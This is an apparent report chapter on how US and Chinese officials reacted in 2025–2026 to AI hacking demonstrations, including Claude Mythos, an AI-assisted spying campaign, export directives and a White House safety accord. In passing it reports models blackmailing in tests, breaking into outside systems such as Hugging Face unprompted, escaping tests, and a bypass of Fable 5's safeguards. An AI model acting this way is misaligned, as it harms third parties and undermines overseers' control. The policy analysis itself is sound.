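Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model. She wondered whether they had wanted the publicity, to show Washington that they could do what it feared. If so, a rival staged this demonstration on purpose. But the hackers may have chosen Claude because it was the better tool. In tests that summer, DeepSeek's newest model had solved a set of hard hacking exercises about 20% less often than Claude Sonnet 4.

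### What politicians and Anthropic made of it

Reactions in Congress varied widely. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wanted restraint. Common Dreams quotes him warning that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulation a priority the next day. He held this view before the disclosure. Five months earlier, according to Axios (2025), he had called it a "fraud" to claim that regulation would make America lose to China.

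Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Murphy's post by alleging that companies like Anthropic use dubious studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out freely available models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Anthropic sells a closed model and would gain from such rules, but its main requests to Congress over the next month were about China.

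Other legislators focused on defending networks. Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates the government's cyber defences, urging him to work with Congress and other agencies on the threat. In a letter of 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Gizmodo reports that it also invited the heads of Google's cloud business and of Quantum Xchange, which sells secure communications, to the same December hearing.

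Anthropic itself stressed competition with China. On 2 December its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) presents the spying campaign as proof that the stakes of the contest with China are "no longer conjecture or speculative". He writes that a China with equal or better AI would have "transformative advantages" in intelligence and war, and that the United States must hold those advantages instead.

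He made four requests:

1. Keep advanced AI chips out of China, including chips slightly less powerful than the best.
2. Tighten American and allied controls on the machines that make chips.
3. Stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad or using leading American models.
4. Agree with allies on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, starting with safety tests before release and published results.

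The first three are denial and the last is a mild form of restraint. Elsewhere in the statement Chhabra urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, which is acquisition. None of it counts as racing, because he did not propose giving up any safety measure.

These remedies were poorly suited to the incident. The hackers didn't need smuggled chips because they were using Claude on computers that Anthropic provided. Limits on access to American models are more relevant, but Anthropic already barred users in China, and the hackers were lying about who they worked for. A better way of spotting such users would have helped, and Anthropic said it was working on that itself.

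Chhabra's case makes more sense as an argument from analogy. If spies could do this much with a model that its owner was watching, they could do more with an equally good model of their own, and having fewer chips would delay their getting one. This reasoning contains the first two steps of the accelerant argument. But Clark had asked for tighter chip controls in June, three months before anyone at Anthropic noticed the hackers, so the spying campaign did not create the policy it supported.

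Meanwhile, the company had changed how it presented misbehaviour by AI models. In June Clark had said that models from every major developer engaged in blackmail. In December Chhabra listed "misaligned behavior" among the risks of Chinese models, alongside censorship and political bias. He reasonably pointed out that Chinese developers rarely publish tests for such behaviour, but a senator who read only his statement could easily have concluded that disobedient AI was a foreign problem.

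Chhabra was still making a similar argument in the summer of 2026. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he put the American lead at six to nine months and said that superior hacking ability for that long "really matters" for national security.

### The bills

At the June hearing, Moolenaar promoted a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where exported AI chips end up. He and Krishnamoorthi also introduced the No Adversarial AI Act against Chinese and Russian models in government. They justified these bills by citing chip smuggling and the committee's investigation of DeepSeek, not the blackmail tests. Krishnamoorthi's planned AGI Safety Act was the only proposal at the hearing that dealt with AI escaping control.

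Five later proposals would restrain AI developers more directly. None of them was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Fit with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025) | Require federal testing of advanced models before release | Covers loss of control, scheming and use by foreign adversaries |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development | Aimed mainly at systems that don't exist yet |
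| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised 2026) | Create a regulator that can block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Not tied to one kind of incident |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff, 2026) | Create a similar regulator and require approval before an advanced model's release | Not tied to one kind of incident |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, 2026) | Create a similar regulator, put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for models' unintended actions | Liability rule fits models that break out of tests |

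The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the clearest connection to misbehaviour tests, because it lists scheming by AI systems among the incidents that the government should test for. It also resembles the classified programme to measure loss of control and weaponisation that Beall had requested in June. Josh Hawley is a Republican and Richard Blumenthal a Democrat, so alarm about AI was not confined to one party. The bill would also have the Energy Department draw up options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. That goes beyond restraint, because a government that took over a superintelligence project to contain it would also own the project.

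Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went furthest with their ban. According to the magazine Reason, in November 2026 Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This is the red line that Beall drew and Moran accepted at the June 2025 hearing. Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to win the race, while Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to stop it. Their shared concern about AI that builds better AI suggests that a narrow ban might find more support than a general one.

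*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) compared the three newest proposals. All three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI draft, which had one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Its liability rule would readily cover cases like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

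A bill's close match to an incident is only weak evidence that the incident led to the bill. By the autumn of 2026, sponsors could draw on the blackmail tests, the spying campaign, Mythos and several escapes, and they were also hearing from voters who feared for their jobs and electricity costs. Timing does rule out some links. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill before Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign, so the campaign cannot have inspired it.

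These five bills are proposals about safety, so they don't show that Congress mostly favoured restraint. A list of bills on chips or data centres would look different. Supporters also risked little while the bills had no prospect of passing. Even if Congress had adopted the SAFE AI Act that December, most of its measures would not have started until mid-2028.

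## Washington's response to Claude Mythos and later disclosures, 2026

While those bills waited in Congress, the executive branch made decisions about particular AI models. Most followed a company's demonstration or disclosure, beginning with Claude Mythos in April. The Trump administration disliked regulation, was in a dispute with Anthropic and wanted to stay ahead of China, so restraint from it would be good evidence for the caution argument. These decisions also test the accelerant argument fairly, because security agencies can use a model that is good at hacking.

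### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities it believed "could reshape cybersecurity". An unrepaired software flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and repairs are slow because the software's maker has to write a patch and every user then has to install it. If Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale, attackers might have found flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

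Anthropic therefore offered the model first to organisations that make or maintain widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners it named that day included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports freely available software that much of the internet runs on. Anthropic later made the programme permanent, with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

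Glasswing was Anthropic's decision, so it isn't one of the five government responses. But it meant nobody in Washington had to order the company to hold back, and it gave officials a staged release they could copy.

### Independent tests and the charge of marketing

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its model sound formidable. By September it and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to impress Wall Street while reassuring governments about risk. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus contained both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Because a frightening claim can be both profitable and true, outsiders needed to test the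 model themselves.

The British government's AI Security Institute was well placed to do so, because it had early access to Mythos and had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023. *That Mythos moment*, an account of the episode by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that the institute's job was to find out whether the model was a real step change, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that Mythos was a step up from earlier models, at a time when such skills were already improving rapidly.

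The institute used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and Mythos succeeded in 73% of those at expert level. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first entry to full control. Mythos was the first AI model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A large bank would defend its network and monitor it for intruders, but nobody did so in the simulation.

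Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought it was too early to judge the "much-hyped" model because the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. This was a fair reading of the April results, although many real networks are poorly defended.

New results soon weakened the doubts. In May a newer version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above even the faster trend, so the jump was not limited to one company or just a product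 of its publicity.

### Bankers, spies and a supplier the Pentagon had blacklisted

The first official response, the warning that Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell gave the banks, was defensive. Later in April, Japan set up a task force on AI and financial security. A letter about AI-discovered software flaws from the office of Republican Rep. Latta cites reports of both the warning and the task force.

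The same letter cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. This opposition slowed the model's release, so it counts as restraint, which is striking from an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone. It could also count as denial, if officials mainly feared that wider access would let the model leak to a rival. Either way, it somewhat weakened defence, because the organisations left out would have to protect their systems without the tool.

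Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also met officials at the White House in April. By then the Pentagon had listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that warns military buyers and contractors against using a supplier, because the company had objected to some military uses of its models. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos while the listing stood.

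The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before Mythos, so the model cannot have caused it. The NSA's use of Mythos is much better evidence that the model influenced Washington. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and it obtained Mythos even though the Pentagon had officially told others to avoid Anthropic. This suggests that the model's hacking ability mattered more to the NSA than the dispute did.

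The agency acquired the model. Whether it was also racing depends partly on whether it used the model to protect American networks or to break into foreign ones, which isn't public.

### The review order

By May the White House had drafted an executive order on reviewing new models before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before they are sold. But the May draft already made the reviews voluntary and stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licences or permits.

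Trump postponed signing the executive order on 21 May, citing the American lead over China. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. He signed on 2 June, after the period of government access had been cut from 90 days to 30.

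The draft that the lobbyists objected to did not include compulsory approval, although people often describe them as having killed such a system. The retreat from the "FDA" idea had come earlier. The clear change in the last twelve days was to the length of a voluntary review.

Protecting the lead over China is a fairly weak objection to a 90-day review, because American researchers could keep training the next model during the review, so the gap between what the two countries' laboratories can do need not shrink. The gap between the models that customers can use would shrink. If the United States is seven months ahead, as Epoch AI estimated that spring, and every American developer waits the full 90 days, that gap would fall to about four months. With a 30-day wait, it would be about six. A long review also reduces companies' sales and slows the use of new models in the economy, which may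 be why company leaders objected.

Trump treated the lead as something that restraint would spend, whereas Chris McGuire had thought that the same lead made restraint affordable.

The signed order combines restraint with defence. Participating companies wait before release, and the government can give selected "trusted partners" early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. This closely resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose who gets access. Nothing suggests that the White House was planning such a scheme before April, and the scheme fits the ability that Mythos displayed. Both points are good evidence that the demonstration had an effect, though voters' worries about AI were pushing in the same direction.

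### A memorandum on military use

Three days after asking companies to let the government check their models before release, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told every part of the national-security establishment to adopt AI faster. The memorandum kept the previous administration's language about human accountability and civil liberties but dropped that administration's requirement for several layers of review before the government deployed AI (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

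The memorandum comes closest to racing of anything in the episode. It provides for large-scale acquisition and gives up a safety measure, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the military is to be "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". The fact sheet also lists agreements the Pentagon made in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks.

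The memorandum's connection to Mythos is much harder to establish. The complaints in it are about bureaucracy and "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The second complaint fits the quarrel with Anthropic better than it fits a demonstration of hacking. Intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's models since at least 2025. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, also reads the memorandum as about dependence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, he writes that the government is among the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

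Mythos may have made that dependence feel more urgent, since a company the Pentagon had blacklisted now had the best hacking model. But the administration already wanted the military to adopt AI faster well before April.

### The export directive

The government took its most forceful step on 12 June, after Anthropic had released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A directive under export-control law ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm advised AI developers to consider how they would check their users' nationality, which few online services do. Anthropic probably cut off Americans too because it is difficult to check nationality.

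MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's explanation that the government acted after learning of a demonstration by Amazon researchers, who had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards mattered more than they would have in April, when Glasswing limited the danger by restricting who could use the model. Once a model has many customers, safety depends on it refusing dangerous requests.

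The directive was formally a measure of denial, meant to keep the models from foreigners, but in practice it took two products off the market, which made it the strongest restraint of the year. Ten days earlier Trump had signed an order stating that it created no compulsory licences. The directive showed that the government could still stop a model's use under its existing powers, without the new regulator that several bills in Congress would create.

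Officials had received evidence of a flaw in the safeguards and responded by restricting access by nationality, which did not address the problem very well. A trick for getting around safeguards works just as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese spy, so an order aimed at foreigners would have left much of the danger in place if Anthropic had been able to carry it out exactly. Officials may simply have used the quickest legal tool available, but their choice also fits the accelerant argument's second step, in which officials judge a dangerous capability by who else might get it.

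The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 gradually and that Mythos 5, the more capable hacking tool, was cleared for release to American organisations. Americans therefore regained access to Mythos 5 first, and some restrictions on others continued after the directive ended.

Politics is another possible explanation. Anthropic had worse relations with the administration than its competitors did, and officials might have handled a similar report about another company's model with a phone call. If a safety finding can get a product shut down overnight, companies, including Anthropic's rivals, have less reason to invite outsiders to look for one.

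### From incidents to an accord

Warnings about AI and hacking continued through the summer, and most were calls for defence. In June an oversight council for allied intelligence agencies told company boards to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Its statement named no AI company, but according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, recent discussion had centred on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

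In August, AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI published a letter urging organisations to use the "defenders' window" before attacks grew more common. The same week, OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

On 1 September OpenAI said its new Astra model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would get the strongest abilities at first. Anthropic's approach from April had become normal practice at its main competitor, though no law required it. Axios presented the move as caution ahead of a share sale, and both caution and the sale could have been real motives.

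Trump brought the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to the White House on 29 September to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. Basu summarised the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

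Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Those failures were mostly misbehaviour by models, which broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the failures began. The accord therefore addresses whether companies can keep control of their own systems, whereas the June order was mainly about what people could do with a hacking model.

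The text is a mild form of restraint. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions possible future laws, which could be firmer. Trump said the same day that he would not "stifle" the technology.

In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each must set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company could meet every December commitment before an auditor had examined any of its models.

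Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated these dates. This supports Anton Leicht's claim in August that control over AI policy was moving to the intelligence agencies. Safety audits would more naturally belong to a standards body or a consumer regulator. An intelligence chief is likely to be good at keeping dangerous findings secret, but has less reason than either to publish an auditor's report.

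### The encryption weaknesses

In July Anthropic published two mathematical attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents designed to resist future quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could describe both openly.

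The findings that became public in December were more serious, and the companies handled them differently. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, explain how the attacks work or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

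That week, speculation was already spreading that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem that much encryption depends on. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.

Two days later the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, it and two other government offices said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks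 and the NSA's. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply.

Officials and companies then coordinated their statements to calm people. One official assured reporters that nobody needed to hoard food, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

The response combined defence with secrecy, a form of denial. Federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which the weaknesses did not affect, were already available as a replacement. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an order Trump signed in June had given agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The disclosure made this existing plan more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

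This is the clearest case in 2026 of a demonstration changing official behaviour, because the NSA gave the companies' disclosures as a reason to hurry. As with DNA screening, a warning about AI hastened a protective measure that experts had recommended for years on other grounds.

Fear of rivals played a part here without leading to a race. The joint statement gives the fact that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research as a reason for everyone to upgrade quickly. The argument that demonstrations speed up a race depends on the belief that rivals will proceed regardless, but that belief can also be a reason to strengthen defenses.

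The NSA's public call for everyone to change their encryption suggests that it wasn't trying to keep an intelligence advantage for as long as possible, though that suspicion is hard to dismiss. The agency intercepts foreign communications, and it warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. A weakness that other governments don't yet understand would help it do the same to them. But the agency probably decided that protecting American networks was worth more than the extra intelligence, or expected others to find the weaknesses soon.

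The secrecy also leaves foreign governments guessing. They now know that Washington has heard about attacks found by models no outsider has tested, but they don't know how strong those attacks are. A state that can't measure a rival's advantage may prepare for the worst, as in the missile gap of the 1950s. The companies could hardly have avoided this risk, since publishing the methods would have been reckless.

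Neither the NSA in its guidance nor the companies in their statement asked anyone to slow AI development. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and added safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

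### Budgets and military programmes

If Mythos had set off a race, the military budget should show it. Spending is better evidence than speeches because officials who fund one thing have less money for others.

The first candidate is the Pentagon's 2027 budget request, which includes nearly $20.5 billion for activities in cyberspace, up 36% from about $15.1 billion in 2026. MeriTalk reports that Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, presented the increase to Congress alongside an overhaul of American cyber forces. But the money also covers ordinary network security, and officials had probably settled most of it before April, since a military budget takes many months to prepare. The cyber request is also a small part of a $1.5 trillion defence request.

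The White House's emergency request to Congress on 24 June, for $87.6 billion, is more informative because officials prepared it after Mythos appeared. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found no money set aside in it for the AI software that the president's June directives called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy. By comparison, the request included $21 billion to replace munitions.

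Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military, so he has an interest in finding a shortage. The figures are still evidence against the idea that Mythos had started a crash programme. The war with Iran doesn't fully explain the omission, because it accounts for only about a third of the request. According to CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, the defence portion mostly reflects the Pentagon's priorities for future conflicts. A new AI hacking programme would have fit naturally there, but officials didn't openly include one.

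The strongest sign in the other direction is a new Pentagon cyber strategy. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials previewed it in September as emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. Models like Mythos would be useful for such a strategy, but the military was already reorganising its cyber forces and could have chosen to emphasise offence without an AI demonstration.

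Washington is not known to have publicly cited Mythos as the reason for any budget, contract or military programme. Secret ones may exist, since governments would keep hacking work secret. The NSA's use of Mythos became public only through news reports.

### Oversight, or access and secrecy?

Each government step can now be set against the test of whether a demonstration caused it or merely came before it.

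| Step | Response | Evidence that a demonstration caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to banks, April | Defence | Strong: it came within days and concerned this model |
| Opposition to wider access, April | Restraint, perhaps denial | Strong: it concerned this model |
| NSA's use of Mythos, spring | Acquisition | Strong: the agency used it despite the Pentagon's listing |
| Review order, 2 June | Restraint and defence | Fairly strong: no known plan before April, but voters were also worried |
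| Memorandum on military AI, 5 June | Acquisition, probably racing | Weak: its stated reasons are bureaucracy and reliance on single vendors |
| Export directive, 12 June | Denial on paper, restraint in practice | Strong: it followed the Amazon report |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Voluntary restraint | Moderate: it followed a run of incidents |
| Encryption warnings, December | Defence and denial | Strong: the NSA cited the disclosures |

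One reading is that a demonstration pushed a government that had opposed oversight towards it. In March the White House wanted to leave AI companies largely unregulated. By May its officials had talked about an FDA for AI, and in June the government forced two models off the market. Because these steps went against the preferences of the administration and its industry allies, they are stronger evidence of the demonstration's effect than a safety measure from politicians who already wanted one.

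The other reading is that officials mostly gained access and secrecy. They obtained Mythos for the NSA, arranged to see new models before the public did, and put an intelligence chief in charge of the companies' safety promises. The White House shortened, withdrew or left voluntary any measure that would have slowed American developers for long. In May, Trump gave the US lead over China as his reason.

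The first reading seems right about what Mythos changed, since the draft order and the opposition to wider access are hard to explain without Mythos. The second describes the resulting policy better, since most of what lasted was defence, denial and early access for the government. Neither reading describes a race started by a demonstration. Competition with China was mainly an argument for weaker restraint, and the memorandum that looks most like racing has the weakest connection to Mythos.

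The public can't find out how the government uses its 30 days with each new model, because the rules for the reviews are confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the rules and objected to a secret process that gives the government priority access (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The order is restraint and defence, as its text suggests, if agencies spend the time testing for dangers and helping companies to patch their software, but it is acquisition if the NSA spends the time collecting flaws to use against foreign networks.

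## Claude Mythos in Beijing and the US–China talks, 2026

The argument that demonstrations speed up a race also depends on how China responded to Mythos. Anthropic doesn't offer its models there, and it left Chinese companies out of Project Glasswing. Chinese officials therefore had to judge Mythos largely from Anthropic's announcement and Americans' reactions to it, much as Stalin had to judge the atomic bomb secondhand before Hiroshima.

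### Respect, suspicion and exclusion

Most Chinese commentators believed what Anthropic said about the model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, describes the mood as slightly grudging esteem. The esteem is a little surprising because Dario Amodei's support for chip controls has earned Claude the nickname "anti-China AI", though Chinese programmers like using Claude.

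A pseudonymous writer for GeekPark, an outlet for entrepreneurs, defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. The writer reasoned that publicising the threat would push people to defend themselves, while releasing the model could set off a chain of disasters. The writer called the decision a high-stakes bet and said nobody yet knew whether it was right, and also noted that Anthropic had accidentally leaked more than 500,000 lines of its own code a week or two earlier.

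An anonymous security researcher told the technology outlet X.PIN that if Anthropic's report was all true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. The researcher admitted to exaggerating and said the published flaws would not let anyone empty a stranger's Alipay account. The bigger change, the researcher said, was that people with no skill might soon attempt attacks that used to take experts months, so the researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

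These two writers treated Mythos as a danger to ordinary users and companies, much as proponents of the caution argument hope people will. Others thought Anthropic was after money. GeekPark's Founder Park compared the arrangement to a protection racket. It imagined Amodei announcing that evil nations were six months to a year behind, then offering to protect companies that shared his values, prioritizing them partly by how much they paid. Cyber Zen Heart noted more mildly that Anthropic was telling customers exactly how strong its best model was while refusing to sell it to them.

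Founder Park also wrote that companies trailing the leaders can't train their own models on the answers of a model that isn't on sale. The writer therefore doubted the common assumption that Chinese companies would soon catch up.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were the most alarmed. They warned that Glasswing's members would improve their defences quickly with Mythos and share what they learned, while Chinese security companies had to work alone. They also pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices run much of the software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Chinese companies would have to find and repair those flaws themselves, which would leave their systems exposed for longer. The analysts expected attacks by foreign states to become harder to detect.

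The worry about repairs is partly overstated, because much of the affected software is freely available and its makers publish their fixes. A Chinese bank can install the same update as an American one, but the Chinese bank gets no head start, and attackers can use a published fix to find the original flaw. Nobody in Glasswing had an obvious reason to check software that only Chinese companies make.

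In the United States, Glasswing looked like restraint, because a company was holding back a dangerous product. IDC's analysts saw it more as denying Chinese companies a defensive tool that American companies were given. A careful release can therefore still alarm a rival. Anthropic could not easily have avoided this, because giving Mythos to Chinese security companies would have meant trusting them not to pass it on to the Chinese state.

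### What officials reportedly feared

By August, Chinese officials were privately anxious about Mythos too. They feared it could become an offensive weapon against China and resented that Anthropic would not let China use it even for ordinary purposes, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The Chinese government had spent the previous year promoting cheap, downloadable AI abroad.

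The fear was reasonable. News outlets had reported that the NSA was using Mythos, and the June order barring foreigners from Anthropic's next models showed that the US government took such systems seriously.

According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Chinese officials had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or other American developers, but were preparing countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. The options included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted entities. The Next Web points out that such penalties would have little effect on Anthropic because it does no business in China.

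None of those options would have given China a model like Mythos, and they were a response to possible American sanctions, not to the model. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a system that reportedly rivalled the best American ones, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had suggested sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's commerce ministry replied that it would take "all necessary measures".

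These accounts rest on anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg about a month before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington. Officials preparing for a negotiation sometimes leak their grievances to gain leverage, so the anxiety may have been real and also useful in the talks. The White House did nothing to calm it. A spokesperson responded to the report by saying the administration was committed to innovation that would expand America's lead over the rest of the world.

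### Did Mythos speed up Chinese AI?

Chinese companies were also building their own systems. The security company 360 claimed to have one that finds software flaws, and the AI developer Zhipu released a model called GLM-5.2. Neither is good evidence that Mythos caused a race, though both could look like responses to it.

360 sells security products, so it gains customers by claiming to match a famous American model. That claim needs outside testing like that done on Mythos by Britain's AI Security Institute. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is an update to an existing model, judging by its number. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and ChinaTalk notes that its declared business was selling access to its models. It would have kept releasing models even if Anthropic had never announced Mythos.

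Moonshot's July release came three months after Mythos, but developers usually spend many months preparing and training a leading model, so the work probably began before Mythos appeared. American officials suspected that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American models. If so, China gained more from the models that American companies sold to the public than from Mythos, which its developer demonstrated but withheld.

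China's chip purchases are more revealing. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with an American licence, because China was trying to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government convinced by Mythos that every month counted would probably have bought as many as it could get. The Chinese government seems to have cared more about independence from American suppliers, a goal that American chip controls had encouraged since 2022.

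Bessent had an interest in making the administration's chip policy look successful, so he is not a neutral witness. Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. Still, a Chinese state project begun after April to develop hacking ability would be better evidence of a race. The reported Chinese reactions don't include one, though such a project could be secret.

### From the May summit to an incident channel

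The US and Chinese governments had discussed AI before Mythos existed. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the meeting did not lead to regular talks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Bessent tied the talks to the American lead in AI and to keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

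A shared fear of terrorists had helped make the American response to AI and biology mostly defensive in 2023, so non-state actors were a promising subject for the talks. But an agreement about them would require more of China than of the United States, because anyone, including criminals, can download many of the leading Chinese models, while the strongest American ones mostly stay on their owners' computers. A serious agreement would probably require China to stop releasing its most capable models for download, and neither government has announced anything of the kind.

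Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that the Chinese side did not immediately say whether it accepted. The discussion was part of the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, as the financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

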